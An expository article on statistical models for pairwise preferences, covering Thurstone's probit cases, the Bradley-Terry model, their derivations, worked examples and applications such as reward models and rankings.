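# Bradley-Terry and Probit Models for Learning Utilities from Pairwise Preferences

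## From pairwise choices to latent utilities

A pairwise comparison records which of two items someone prefers, such as two wines, chess players, job offers or chatbot answers. Given enough comparisons, a statistical model can assign each item a latent utility, an unobserved number used to predict how often one item will be preferred to another. The two main models are probit and Bradley-Terry. The probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes Gaussian noise in every judgement. The Bradley-Terry model instead uses a logistic curve for the probability of a choice, but is otherwise nearly identical in structure.

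Much of the current interest comes from artificial intelligence. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses to a prompt, to people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Evaluators use the same statistical methods to rank AI systems. For example, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) turns listeners' choices between synthetic voices in Indian languages into a leaderboard. Researchers also ask language models to choose between pairs of options, to measure what the models prefer.

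### Why compare instead of score

Scores seem to provide more information than pairwise comparisons. A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison carries at most one bit, and sorting a set of scores recovers every comparison between the items. By this argument, there would be no reason to collect comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants to a scoring or a comparing version of the same questions. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparisons had fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. When people judged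 the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of those derived from numerical estimates. For distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. There was almost no gap for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where no true answer exists and "error" meant disagreement between participants.

Scores are also less consistent because people use a scale differently, so that one judge's 4 is another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparing and by rating them. Agreement between experts, on an index where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. AI judges can show the same pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse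 in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models' verdicts on the same candidates correlated at 0.71 when the models compared candidates and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately on the attributes under study. Separate scores for quality correlated better, at 0.59 or above, so the size of the gain from comparison depends on what the judge assesses.

Comparing items is not always better than rating them. Shah and colleagues also showed that, under Thurstone's model, the estimation error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as judgements accumulate. Comparing is more accurate only if its noise is low enough to make up for each judgement providing a single bit, so they advise trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. Comparisons also have no zero point. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if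 one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to order the paintings but still needed ratings to establish what a 4 out of 5 meant.

### Why the same question gets different answers

If people always answered the same way, comparisons would yield only a ranking, but inconsistent answers also make it possible to estimate how far apart the items are. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noted that an observer who judges the same pair on successive occasions gives different judgements. He concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the item with the higher impression on a given occasion wins. The closer two items' most common values are, the more often the items swap places, so the frequency of swaps carries information about the distance between them.

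In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample. As a rough model, suppose that a person picks the favoured response with the same probability $p$ on both days, independently and with no ties. The two answers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. So a person who picks the favoured response four times out of five would reverse their choice in about a third of repeats.

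Choices also vary because people differ. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes variation across a population, whose members have different tastes, from variation within a single person, who may make mistakes, have shifting preferences or even like randomness. If each judge sees each pair only once, the data mix the two kinds of variation. Thurstone accepted such group data for practical purposes, so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

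A harder problem is that some answers may express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts often has a weak preference for A. But they object that the standard models cannot distinguish this person from someone who has no view and answers anyway, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or order of the options. For example, if the order is random, someone torn between A and B and someone who always picks the option on the left will both split evenly between A and B, so the models treat their answers alike.

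### The general model

For items $i$ and $j$ in a set of $n$ items, the choice probability $p(i, j)$ is the probability that a judge comparing the two picks $i$. If the judge must pick one, then $p(j, i) = 1 - p(i, j)$. Ten items form 45 pairs, which gives 45 separate probabilities, and we have not yet made any assumption about how they are related.

The model connects them by giving each item a utility $u_i$ and assuming that only the difference between two utilities matters:

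$$p(i, j) = F(u_i - u_j)$$

The function $F$, called the link function, increases from 0 to 1, so a larger lead in utility means a higher chance of winning. It also satisfies $F(-x) = 1 - F(x)$, so the two probabilities for a pair add up to one. Therefore $F(0) = 1/2$, and two items of equal utility are equally likely to be chosen. Cattelan gives this general form and derives the two standard models from it, Thurstone's by taking $F$ to be the normal distribution function and Bradley-Terry by taking it to be the logistic one. Ten utilities now determine all 45 probabilities. Nine numbers are enough, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged.

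Thurstone's fluctuating impressions explain where such a function could come from. Suppose that on each occasion item $i$ has a momentary value $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and that the judge picks the item with the higher value. Item $i$ then beats item $j$ when

$$u_i + \varepsilon_i > u_j + \varepsilon_j, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j$$

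The probability of this event depends only on $u_i - u_j$. $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$, so the choice of noise distribution determines the link function. If the noise terms are independent and have the same continuous distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, which gives $F(-x) = 1 - F(x)$. A model of this kind, in which each item's utility varies randomly from one comparison to the next and the item with the higher value wins, is called a random utility model.

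The same formula has another interpretation. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) contrasts random utility models with fixed utility models, in which the utilities stay constant and the choice itself is probabilistic. For both standard link functions, the two interpretations give identical choice probabilities, so no number of pairwise answers can distinguish between them. The noise in the model is therefore not evidence of what goes on in a judge's head.

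### Orderings, utilities and probabilities

People easily confuse preference orderings, utilities and choice probabilities. A survey that Cattelan reanalyses helps to distinguish them. In it, 303 economics students in Vienna considered each pair of six universities and said which they would prefer for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference.

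The ordering shows only that London ranks above Paris, while the utilities also show how far apart they are. With Gaussian noise and Stockholm as the zero point, Cattelan's fit gives London a utility of 0.982 and Paris 0.561. The difference of 0.421 has no familiar unit and is meaningful only through the link function, which converts it into a 0.66 probability of choosing London over Paris. The raw share is almost the same if each university receives half of the undecided students. Utilities of 5 and 0 would give the same ordering but make London a near-certain winner, and under another link function a different utility gap would correspond to the same 0.66 probability.

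The 0.66 is the probability that a student drawn at random from this group chooses London when asked. It doesn't mean that London is 66% better, or that a typical student would choose London two times out of three. The students could all have had firm preferences, with about two thirds of them preferring London.

### How the models arose

Thurstone worked in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, where subjects compare weights or shades of grey. He applied the same reasoning to things with no physical measure, such as the quality of handwriting or opinions on public disputes.

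The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the other model while trying to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Some authors date his paper to 1928 and others to 1929. He gave each player a positive strength $s_i$ and let player $i$ beat player $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i + s_j)$. Glickman remarks in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo simply asserted this formula. The field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo, and it took their names. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to compare items by the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale. Those logarithms are the utilities of the general model.

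In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom, which requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out this justification along with more than a dozen others. The economist Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into the study of demand in the 1970s. By his own account in ACCESS Magazine, his team surveyed commuters before San Francisco's BART rail system opened and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station.

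### The likelihood of a set of comparisons

Zermelo's method of fitting works for any link function. He looked for the strengths under which the results of the tournament were most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times that item $i$ beat item $j$. If the comparisons are independent of each other once the utilities are given, their probabilities multiply:

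$$L(u) = \prod_{i<j} F(u_i - u_j)^{w_{ij}} \, F(u_j - u_i)^{w_{ji}}$$

This product, as a function of the utilities, is the likelihood. It assumes that the comparisons are independent, which Cattelan regards as sound when a different person makes each comparison but doubtful when one person makes many. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis also assumes that the selection of pairs is unrelated to the utilities.

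A small invented table shows the likelihood at work. Judges compare three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first item | Wins for the second item |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 | 2 |
| B against C | 7 | 3 |
| A against C | 6 | 4 |

The likelihood has one factor for each cell:

$$L = F(u_A - u_B)^8 \, F(u_B - u_A)^2 \, F(u_B - u_C)^7 \, F(u_C - u_B)^3 \, F(u_A - u_C)^6 \, F(u_C - u_A)^4$$

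Only two differences are free. Write $x = u_A - u_B$ and $y = u_B - u_C$, so that $u_A - u_C = x + y$, and use the symmetry of $F$:

$$L = F(x)^8 \, [1 - F(x)]^2 \; F(y)^7 \, [1 - F(y)]^3 \; F(x+y)^6 \, [1 - F(x+y)]^4$$

If all three utilities are equal, every factor is a power of one half and $L = (1/2)^{30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, for any link function. If the three choice probabilities could match the observed shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 exactly, $L$ would be about $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly nineteen times higher. No utilities can achieve this, because matching the first two rows requires $F(x) = 0.8$ and $F(y) = 0.7$. Both differences are then positive, so $F(x + y)$ must exceed 0.8, but A beat C only six times in ten. Any fit must therefore miss at least one of the observed shares, and the shape of $F$ affects how the misfit is distributed across the three pairs.

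## The probit model: Gaussian noise in each judgement

Thurstone chose the link function by assuming that the momentary impression of each item follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. His law of comparative judgment converts the share of judgements that favour one item into a distance between the two items. The full law is more flexible than the general model $F(u_i - u_j)$ because the amount of noise can differ from pair to pair.

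### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone described each item $i$ by the centre of its distribution of impressions, which serves as the latent utility $u_i$, and by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that distribution, which he called the discriminal dispersion. Let $X_i$ and $X_j$ be the values of items $i$ and $j$ on a given occasion.

If the two values are jointly normal, their difference is also normal. Its mean is $u_i - u_j$, and its variance is

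$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. Item $i$ wins when the difference is positive. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, find the probability of this by integrating the normal density. A shorter route is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which leaves a standard normal variable $Z$:

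$$p(i, j) = P(X_i - X_j > 0) = P\left(Z > -\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and the last step uses its symmetry. Thurstone wrote the law in inverse form, $u_i - u_j = \sigma_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}(p(i, j))$, which converts the observed share of judgements preferring $i$ to $j$ into a difference in utility.

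The correlation can be positive or negative. A reader in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens, which makes the correlation positive. But an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes the correlation negative. Positive correlation shrinks $\sigma_{ij}$, so the better item wins more often.

For a single observer, Thurstone treated normality as part of the definition of the psychological scale rather than as an assumption about the mind. He defined the scale as whatever spacing makes the fluctuations normal, and said of its physical reality that "we certainly have not the remotest idea what it may be like". The definition can still fail, because the spacing that makes one item's distribution normal must also work for neighbouring items. Thurstone reported in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the distributions were reasonably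 close to normal in most of his experiments, although the normal curve did not apply to certain stimuli. He accepted that normality is a real assumption for a group of people.

### Thurstone's special cases

If every pair has its own correlation, each observed share adds a new unknown, and Thurstone called the resulting problem insoluble. He therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case I applies the law to a single observer and Case II applies it to a group, both with one correlation shared by all pairs. Case IV approximates Case III to simplify calculation by hand.

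| Version | Noise | Standard deviation of the difference | Free parameters for $n$ items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases I and II | One correlation shared by all pairs | $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho\sigma_i\sigma_j}$ | $2n - 1$ |
| Case III | Independent, with a separate variance for each item | $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$ | $2n - 2$ |
| Case V | Independent, with equal variances | The same for every pair | $n - 1$ |

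In Case III, an item that judges place consistently can have a smaller standard deviation than one whose placement varies widely. Two pairs of items can therefore have equal preference shares but different distances between their items. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, gives an example with three items, A, B and C, each with a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the one before. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's above B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, although the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first.

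Case V rules this out by making all the variances equal. If each variance is set to one half, $\sigma_{ij} = 1$ and the law reduces to

$$p(i, j) = \Phi(u_i - u_j)$$

This is the general model with $\Phi$ as its link function, and Cattelan used it to fit the Vienna survey of universities. Tsukida and Gupta note that the noise need not be independent. Equal correlations are enough, because $\sigma_{ij}$ is then the same for every pair.

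Tsukida and Gupta call Case V the simplest and most popular version. It needs only one number per item, and each observed share converts directly into a distance. They also show that finding the maximum likelihood utilities is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a fit that is only locally best. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same equal-noise assumption but uses a logistic curve. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

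Thurstone later ran such a test in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. The predicted shares differed from the observed ones by 0.0355 on average under Case V and by 0.0249 under Case III. Case III has twelve more free parameters, which would normally improve the fit somewhat even if the variances were equal. But with 250 pupils, chance alone moves an observed share by about 0.025 on average when the true share is one half, and by about 0.015 when it is 0.9. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of Case III's error, but not all of Case V's.

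He also proposed a check that requires no fitting. It converts the shares to distances with $\Phi^{-1}$ and plots one item's distances from all the others against another item's. Under Case V the two sets differ by a constant, so the points should lie along a line with slope one. Any other slope suggests unequal variances.

### The pony and the bicycle

Correlation matters most when some items are much more alike than others. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example that earlier authors credited to L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, the same as the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still hesitates between the new bicycle and the pony, but immediately chooses the new bicycle over the first.

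No model with equal, independent noise can reproduce these choices. If the plain bicycle ties with the pony, then $u_{\text{plain}} = u_{\text{pony}}$, and therefore

$$p(\text{bell}, \text{pony}) = F(u_{\text{bell}} - u_{\text{pony}}) = F(u_{\text{bell}} - u_{\text{plain}}) = p(\text{bell}, \text{plain})$$

If the bicycle with a bell is chosen over the plain bicycle 99% of the time, then under the model it must also be chosen over the pony 99% of the time. This holds for any shape of $F$, so replacing Gaussian noise with logistic noise would not help.

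Now suppose that the noise has standard deviation 1 for all three items, but that the two bicycles' fluctuations have a correlation of 0.999 with each other and none with the pony's. Let the plain bicycle and the pony have utility 0, and the bicycle with the bell 0.1. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.999} \approx 0.045$ between the bicycles, and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ between either bicycle and the pony. The lead of 0.1 is more than two standard deviations in the first comparison and a fourteenth of one in the second:

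| Choice probability | Independent noise, bell worth 0.1 | Independent noise, bell worth 3.16 | Correlated noise, bell worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell over plain bicycle | 0.528 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Bell over pony | 0.528 | 0.987 | 0.528 |
| Plain bicycle over pony | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whatever makes bicycles appealing at a particular moment applies to both bicycles, so it cancels when the child compares them, leaving only the bell. It does not cancel when the child compares a bicycle with the pony. If the plain bicycle exactly ties with the pony, the bicycle with the bell must beat the pony slightly more than half the time, so the second "tie" is only a near-tie.

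He and Natenzon describe $\sigma_{ij}$ as a distance between items, so the choice probability depends on the utility difference divided by that distance. They illustrate the effect with an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one of a different shape. Case V predicts the same percentage for both comparisons.

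Case III can also account for the child's choices, by giving the bicycles very little noise and the pony a lot. This fails if the shop adds a second pony with a nicer saddle, which the child always prefers to the first. The ponies then need little noise too, so the bicycles can no longer both come close to tying with both ponies. If each improved version beats its plain version 99% of the time and the noise is independent, at least one of the four bicycle-pony pairs must split 79 to 21 or more unevenly. If the noise is instead correlated within each kind of gift, all four pairs can be close to ties.

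Correlations are hard to estimate, however. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone’s Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, explain that researchers long avoided correlated models because fitting them by maximum likelihood requires normal integrals in many dimensions. These models also have too many parameters to estimate from the overall shares for each pair. Ten items form 45 pairs, but their means and covariances include 53 free parameters even after the necessary constraints. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández therefore model the pattern of answers that each person gives across all the pairs.

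Even those patterns do not fully determine the correlations. Adding the same random amount to every item's value changes no choice, so a model with no correlations fits exactly as well as one in which every correlation is 0.5 and the utilities and any pair-specific noise are suitably rescaled. The data can show that the values of two bicycles vary together more than those of a bicycle and a pony, but not that the correlation between the bicycles is 0.999.

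### How many items Case III needs

Case III gives each of $n$ items a utility and a standard deviation, for $2n$ parameters in total. One utility can be set to 0, as in the general model. One standard deviation can be set to 1, because multiplying all the utilities and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. That leaves $2n - 2$ free parameters. The data supply one choice probability for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

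| Items | Free parameters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |

Comparisons among three items cannot determine both the utilities and the standard deviations, however many judgements are collected. For example, if A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, all with standard deviation 1, then A beats B with probability 0.76, B beats C with probability 0.76, and A beats C with probability 0.92. Utilities of 3.87, 1.58 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.55, 2 and 1 give the same three probabilities. B's utility is halfway from C's to A's in the first solution, but about two fifths of the way in the second.

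Thurstone noted that at least four items are needed, since four items give six equations in six unknowns. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no utilities will fit. If all the utilities are equal, every choice probability is one half whatever the standard deviations are, so the data contain no information about the standard deviations. For the same reason, the standard deviations are hard to estimate when the utilities are close together.

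With four items, there are also no spare data to test the model. With five, there are two more equations than unknowns, so the observed choices can contradict Case III even when they contain no cycle. With ten, there are 27 more equations than unknowns.

### What the variance could mean

A large $\sigma_i$ moves the choice probabilities of every comparison involving item $i$ towards one half. A large $\sigma_i$ can have several causes, and Thurstone used it to represent more than one of them. In *Psychophysical Analysis* it measures ambiguity, as when a handwriting specimen in an unfamiliar German script receives uncertain or prejudiced judgements. In the Chicago study the largest dispersion was for Jews, and he concluded that the pupils' attitudes varied more towards them than towards any other group. A pupil with a fixed strong opinion, favourable or hostile, would contribute to that variance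 without being uncertain.

The correlation is ambiguous in the same way. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment on snacks in which KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61%. The paper shows that a population of people with fixed rankings, none of whom hesitate, would produce the same figures. In this population, 58% rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, and the remaining 3% rank Fruit Snacks between the two chocolates. So although the figures resemble the pony example, they don't establish that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. A probit model fitted to the overall shares could represent these differences in taste as correlated noise, just as it would represent the child's hesitation.

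Asking one person about the same pair repeatedly can separate the two explanations, because the answer changes only if that person's values fluctuate. The explanations also differ on whether one person can answer in a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández note that Thurstone's model gives such a cycle zero probability if each person draws one set of values and uses it for all pairs. Real respondents sometimes answer in cycles, so in 1987 the psychometrician Yoshio Takane added a separate random error for each pair. This error represents inconsistency within a person, and the model's other noise represents differences between people.

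Mistakes such as pressing the wrong button need a third kind of noise. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) simulates listening tests in which each sound has its own standard deviation, representing noise and the listeners' uncertainty, and some results are then reversed at random, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. If a tenth of answers are reversed, even a much better sound wins only 90% of the time. Under Case III, its probability of winning approaches 1 as the gap between the sounds grows, so no choice of variances can reproduce these errors across all gaps.

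Vagueness is even harder to represent with one variance per item. Someone may find a job abroad easy to compare with other jobs abroad but impossible to compare with a job at home, so the difficulty depends on the pair. When the judge is a language model, its answers may also change with the wording of the prompt. One variance can summarise the combined effect of all these causes on a particular set of choice probabilities, and it may predict well for the same judges and questions. But it cannot show which cause is responsible, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same when the mixture of causes changes. A model with unequal variances also guarantees only weaker transitivity conditions than Case V does.

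### Gaussian process preference learning and TrueSkill

Gaussian noise is also convenient when the utilities are uncertain. If beliefs about the first option's utility minus the second's follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the judgement adds standard normal noise, the probability of choosing the first option is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1 + s^2})$. Two well-known machine learning methods use this result.

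Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced Gaussian process preference learning in 2005. The method keeps the Case V choice probability but makes utility a function of an item's features, such as the price and size of a flat. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of items are jointly normal. Items with similar features usually receive similar utilities, so the method can predict choices about items that nobody has compared. Tsukida and Gupta suggest a simpler version, with an independent normal prior for each item's utility. Unlike the correlations in the pony example, those in a Gaussian process describe beliefs about utilities and do not imply correlated noise in the judgements.

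TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, describes its belief about each player's skill by a mean $m_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$. In every game a player's performance equals their skill plus Gaussian noise with variance $\beta^2$, and the better performance wins. Leaving draws aside, the predicted probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2 + 2\beta^2}}\right)$$

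The formula looks like Case III, but $s_i$ measures uncertainty about a player's skill rather than how erratically they play. It is large for newcomers and shrinks as their results come in, while $\beta$ stays the same. In Case III, more comparisons make the estimate of $\sigma_i$ more precise but do not shrink $\sigma_i$ itself.

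## The Bradley-Terry model and how it differs from the probit model

In Zermelo's version of the Bradley-Terry model, an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

$$p(i, j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. Strengths of 40 and 10 give the same probability, since it depends only on their ratio.

The logistic form is the same formula in different units. Let $u_i = \log s_i$ and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $s_i$:

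$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + s_j/s_i} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so this is the general model with $F = \sigma$. The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $s_i/s_j$, and the log-odds are the lead $u_i - u_j$. This makes the utilities easier to interpret than probit utilities, because each 0.69 increase in the lead doubles the odds. The item that wins 80% of the time has odds of four to one, so its lead is $\log 4$, about 1.39. On the logistic version of the Elo scale for chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the same lead is about 241 points.

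### Odds that multiply

The statistician I. J. Good derived the model in 1955 from a rule about chains of comparisons. If the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B, and 4 to 1 that B beats C, then they are 16 to 1 that A beats C. In general,

$$\frac{p(i, k)}{p(k, i)} = \frac{p(i, j)}{p(j, i)} \times \frac{p(j, k)}{p(k, j)}$$

To derive the model from this rule, we pick any item $r$ as a reference and let $s_i$ be the odds that $i$ beats $r$. The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are then the odds that $i$ beats $r$ times the odds that $r$ beats $j$, which is $s_i \cdot 1/s_j = s_i/s_j$.

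The rule is stronger than the consistency we would naturally expect, that if A does better than B against one opponent, it will also do better against others. Many rules would guarantee that. Hamilton and colleagues describe a defence of this one that Thomas Jech gave in 1983. Suppose A and C never meet, but both play B. Jech counts a win for A over C when A beats B and B beats C, counts a win for C when both results are reversed, and ignores everything else. The odds for A over C are then exactly the product of the odds for A over B and for B over C. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". His argument shows how to score indirect evidence, but doesn't show that A would have the same odds in a direct match with C. In the probit model, the values of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ add up along a chain instead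 of the log-odds, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Good's rule is equivalent to requiring that the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A be as probable as the same cycle in reverse. The invented table in the first section violates this, since its shares give $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.224$ in one direction and $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ in the other.

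### Win totals

In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber assumed that, for a fixed schedule of comparisons, the items' win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so the two sets of results must have the same probability. This is the condition on cycles, and it implies the Bradley-Terry model.

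The likelihood shows the same property from the other side. If $w_i$ is the total number of wins for item $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ and $j$ met, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_i w_i u_i - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij} \log(e^{u_i} + e^{u_j})$$

A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the schedule and each item's total number of wins. In the invented table, these totals are 14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C.

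This premise suits some purposes, such as a league table that people can check by counting wins. But it also means that, for a fixed schedule, beating the champion earns no more credit than beating the weakest player. The schedule itself matters, because a player with harder opponents needs fewer wins to reach the same rating. In the probit model, it also matters which opponents a player beat, and unexpected wins count for more.

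Maximising this likelihood makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Of all the sets of choice probabilities that match these totals, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so they add the least structure beyond the totals. Fang and colleagues compare this to the role of the Gaussian distribution and treat Bradley-Terry as the base model for pairwise comparisons. However, Luce doubted that maximising entropy had much to do with choice, and the argument depends on assuming that win totals are the right thing to match.

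### Gumbel noise

The model also follows from a random utility model, if the noise terms are independent and have the Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Item $i$'s momentary value $X_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$ then satisfies $P(X_i \le x) = \exp(-s_i e^{-x})$, where $s_i = e^{u_i}$. Item $i$ wins if $X_j$ falls below $X_i$. Taking each possible value $x$ of $X_i$ in turn gives

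$$p(i, j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \underbrace{\exp(-s_j e^{-x})}_{P(X_j \le x)} \; \underbrace{s_i e^{-x} \exp(-s_i e^{-x})}_{\text{density of } X_i} \, dx = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The two exponentials combine into $\exp(-(s_i + s_j)e^{-x})$, and the integral of $e^{-x}\exp(-ce^{-x})$ is $1/c$.

In 1967, W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh suggested why a judge's noise might have this shape, in an explanation that Hamilton and colleagues retell. Suppose that an impression results from many small independent stimuli. If the judge responds to their average, the impression is approximately Gaussian, which leads to the probit model. If the judge responds to the strongest one, then for many common types of stimulus the impression is approximately Gumbel, which leads to Bradley-Terry. The strongest stimulus might well determine how loud a sound seems, but this is a less convincing account of how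 someone compares two essays. The assumption of independent noise also failed in the example of the pony and the two bicycles.

### Luce's choice axiom and Yellott's theorem

Luce's axiom of 1959 is about choices from sets of any size. Let $p_S(i)$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from the set $S$, and let $T$ be a larger set that contains $S$. The axiom requires that

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

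Under this axiom, removing options leaves the probabilities of choosing the others in the same proportions. Setting $s_i = p_T(i)$ and letting $S$ contain only $i$ and $j$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions. For complex ones, he expected people to narrow the options in stages, for example by choosing between fish and meat before choosing a dish, and he thought the outcome would probably depend on the categories.

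Independent Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for sets of every size. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) considers Thurstone models whose noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every item, not necessarily a normal one. Among these models, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy the axiom for choices among three options. For pairs alone, other distributions also produce exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The theorem does not cover models in which the noise is correlated or its distribution differs between items.

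Yellott also showed that a weaker assumption is enough to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a shop stocks one copy of each of three books and then replaces them with five copies of each. If this never changes the probability that a customer chooses a particular title, the noise must be Gumbel. However, choices among three options do not always reveal the noise distribution. He later constructed two differently shaped distributions that no experiment with three objects could tell apart, contrary to his earlier conjecture.

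### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The judge picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. For a ranking with item $i_1$ first and $i_n$ last,

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{s_{i_j}}{s_{i_j} + s_{i_{j+1}} + \dots + s_{i_n}}$$

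If A has strength 4, and B and C each have strength 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is $4/6 \times 1/2 = 0.333$. The model is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each item's log strength and sorting the items from highest to lowest. The probability that A ranks above B is $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$, whatever other items are in the set.

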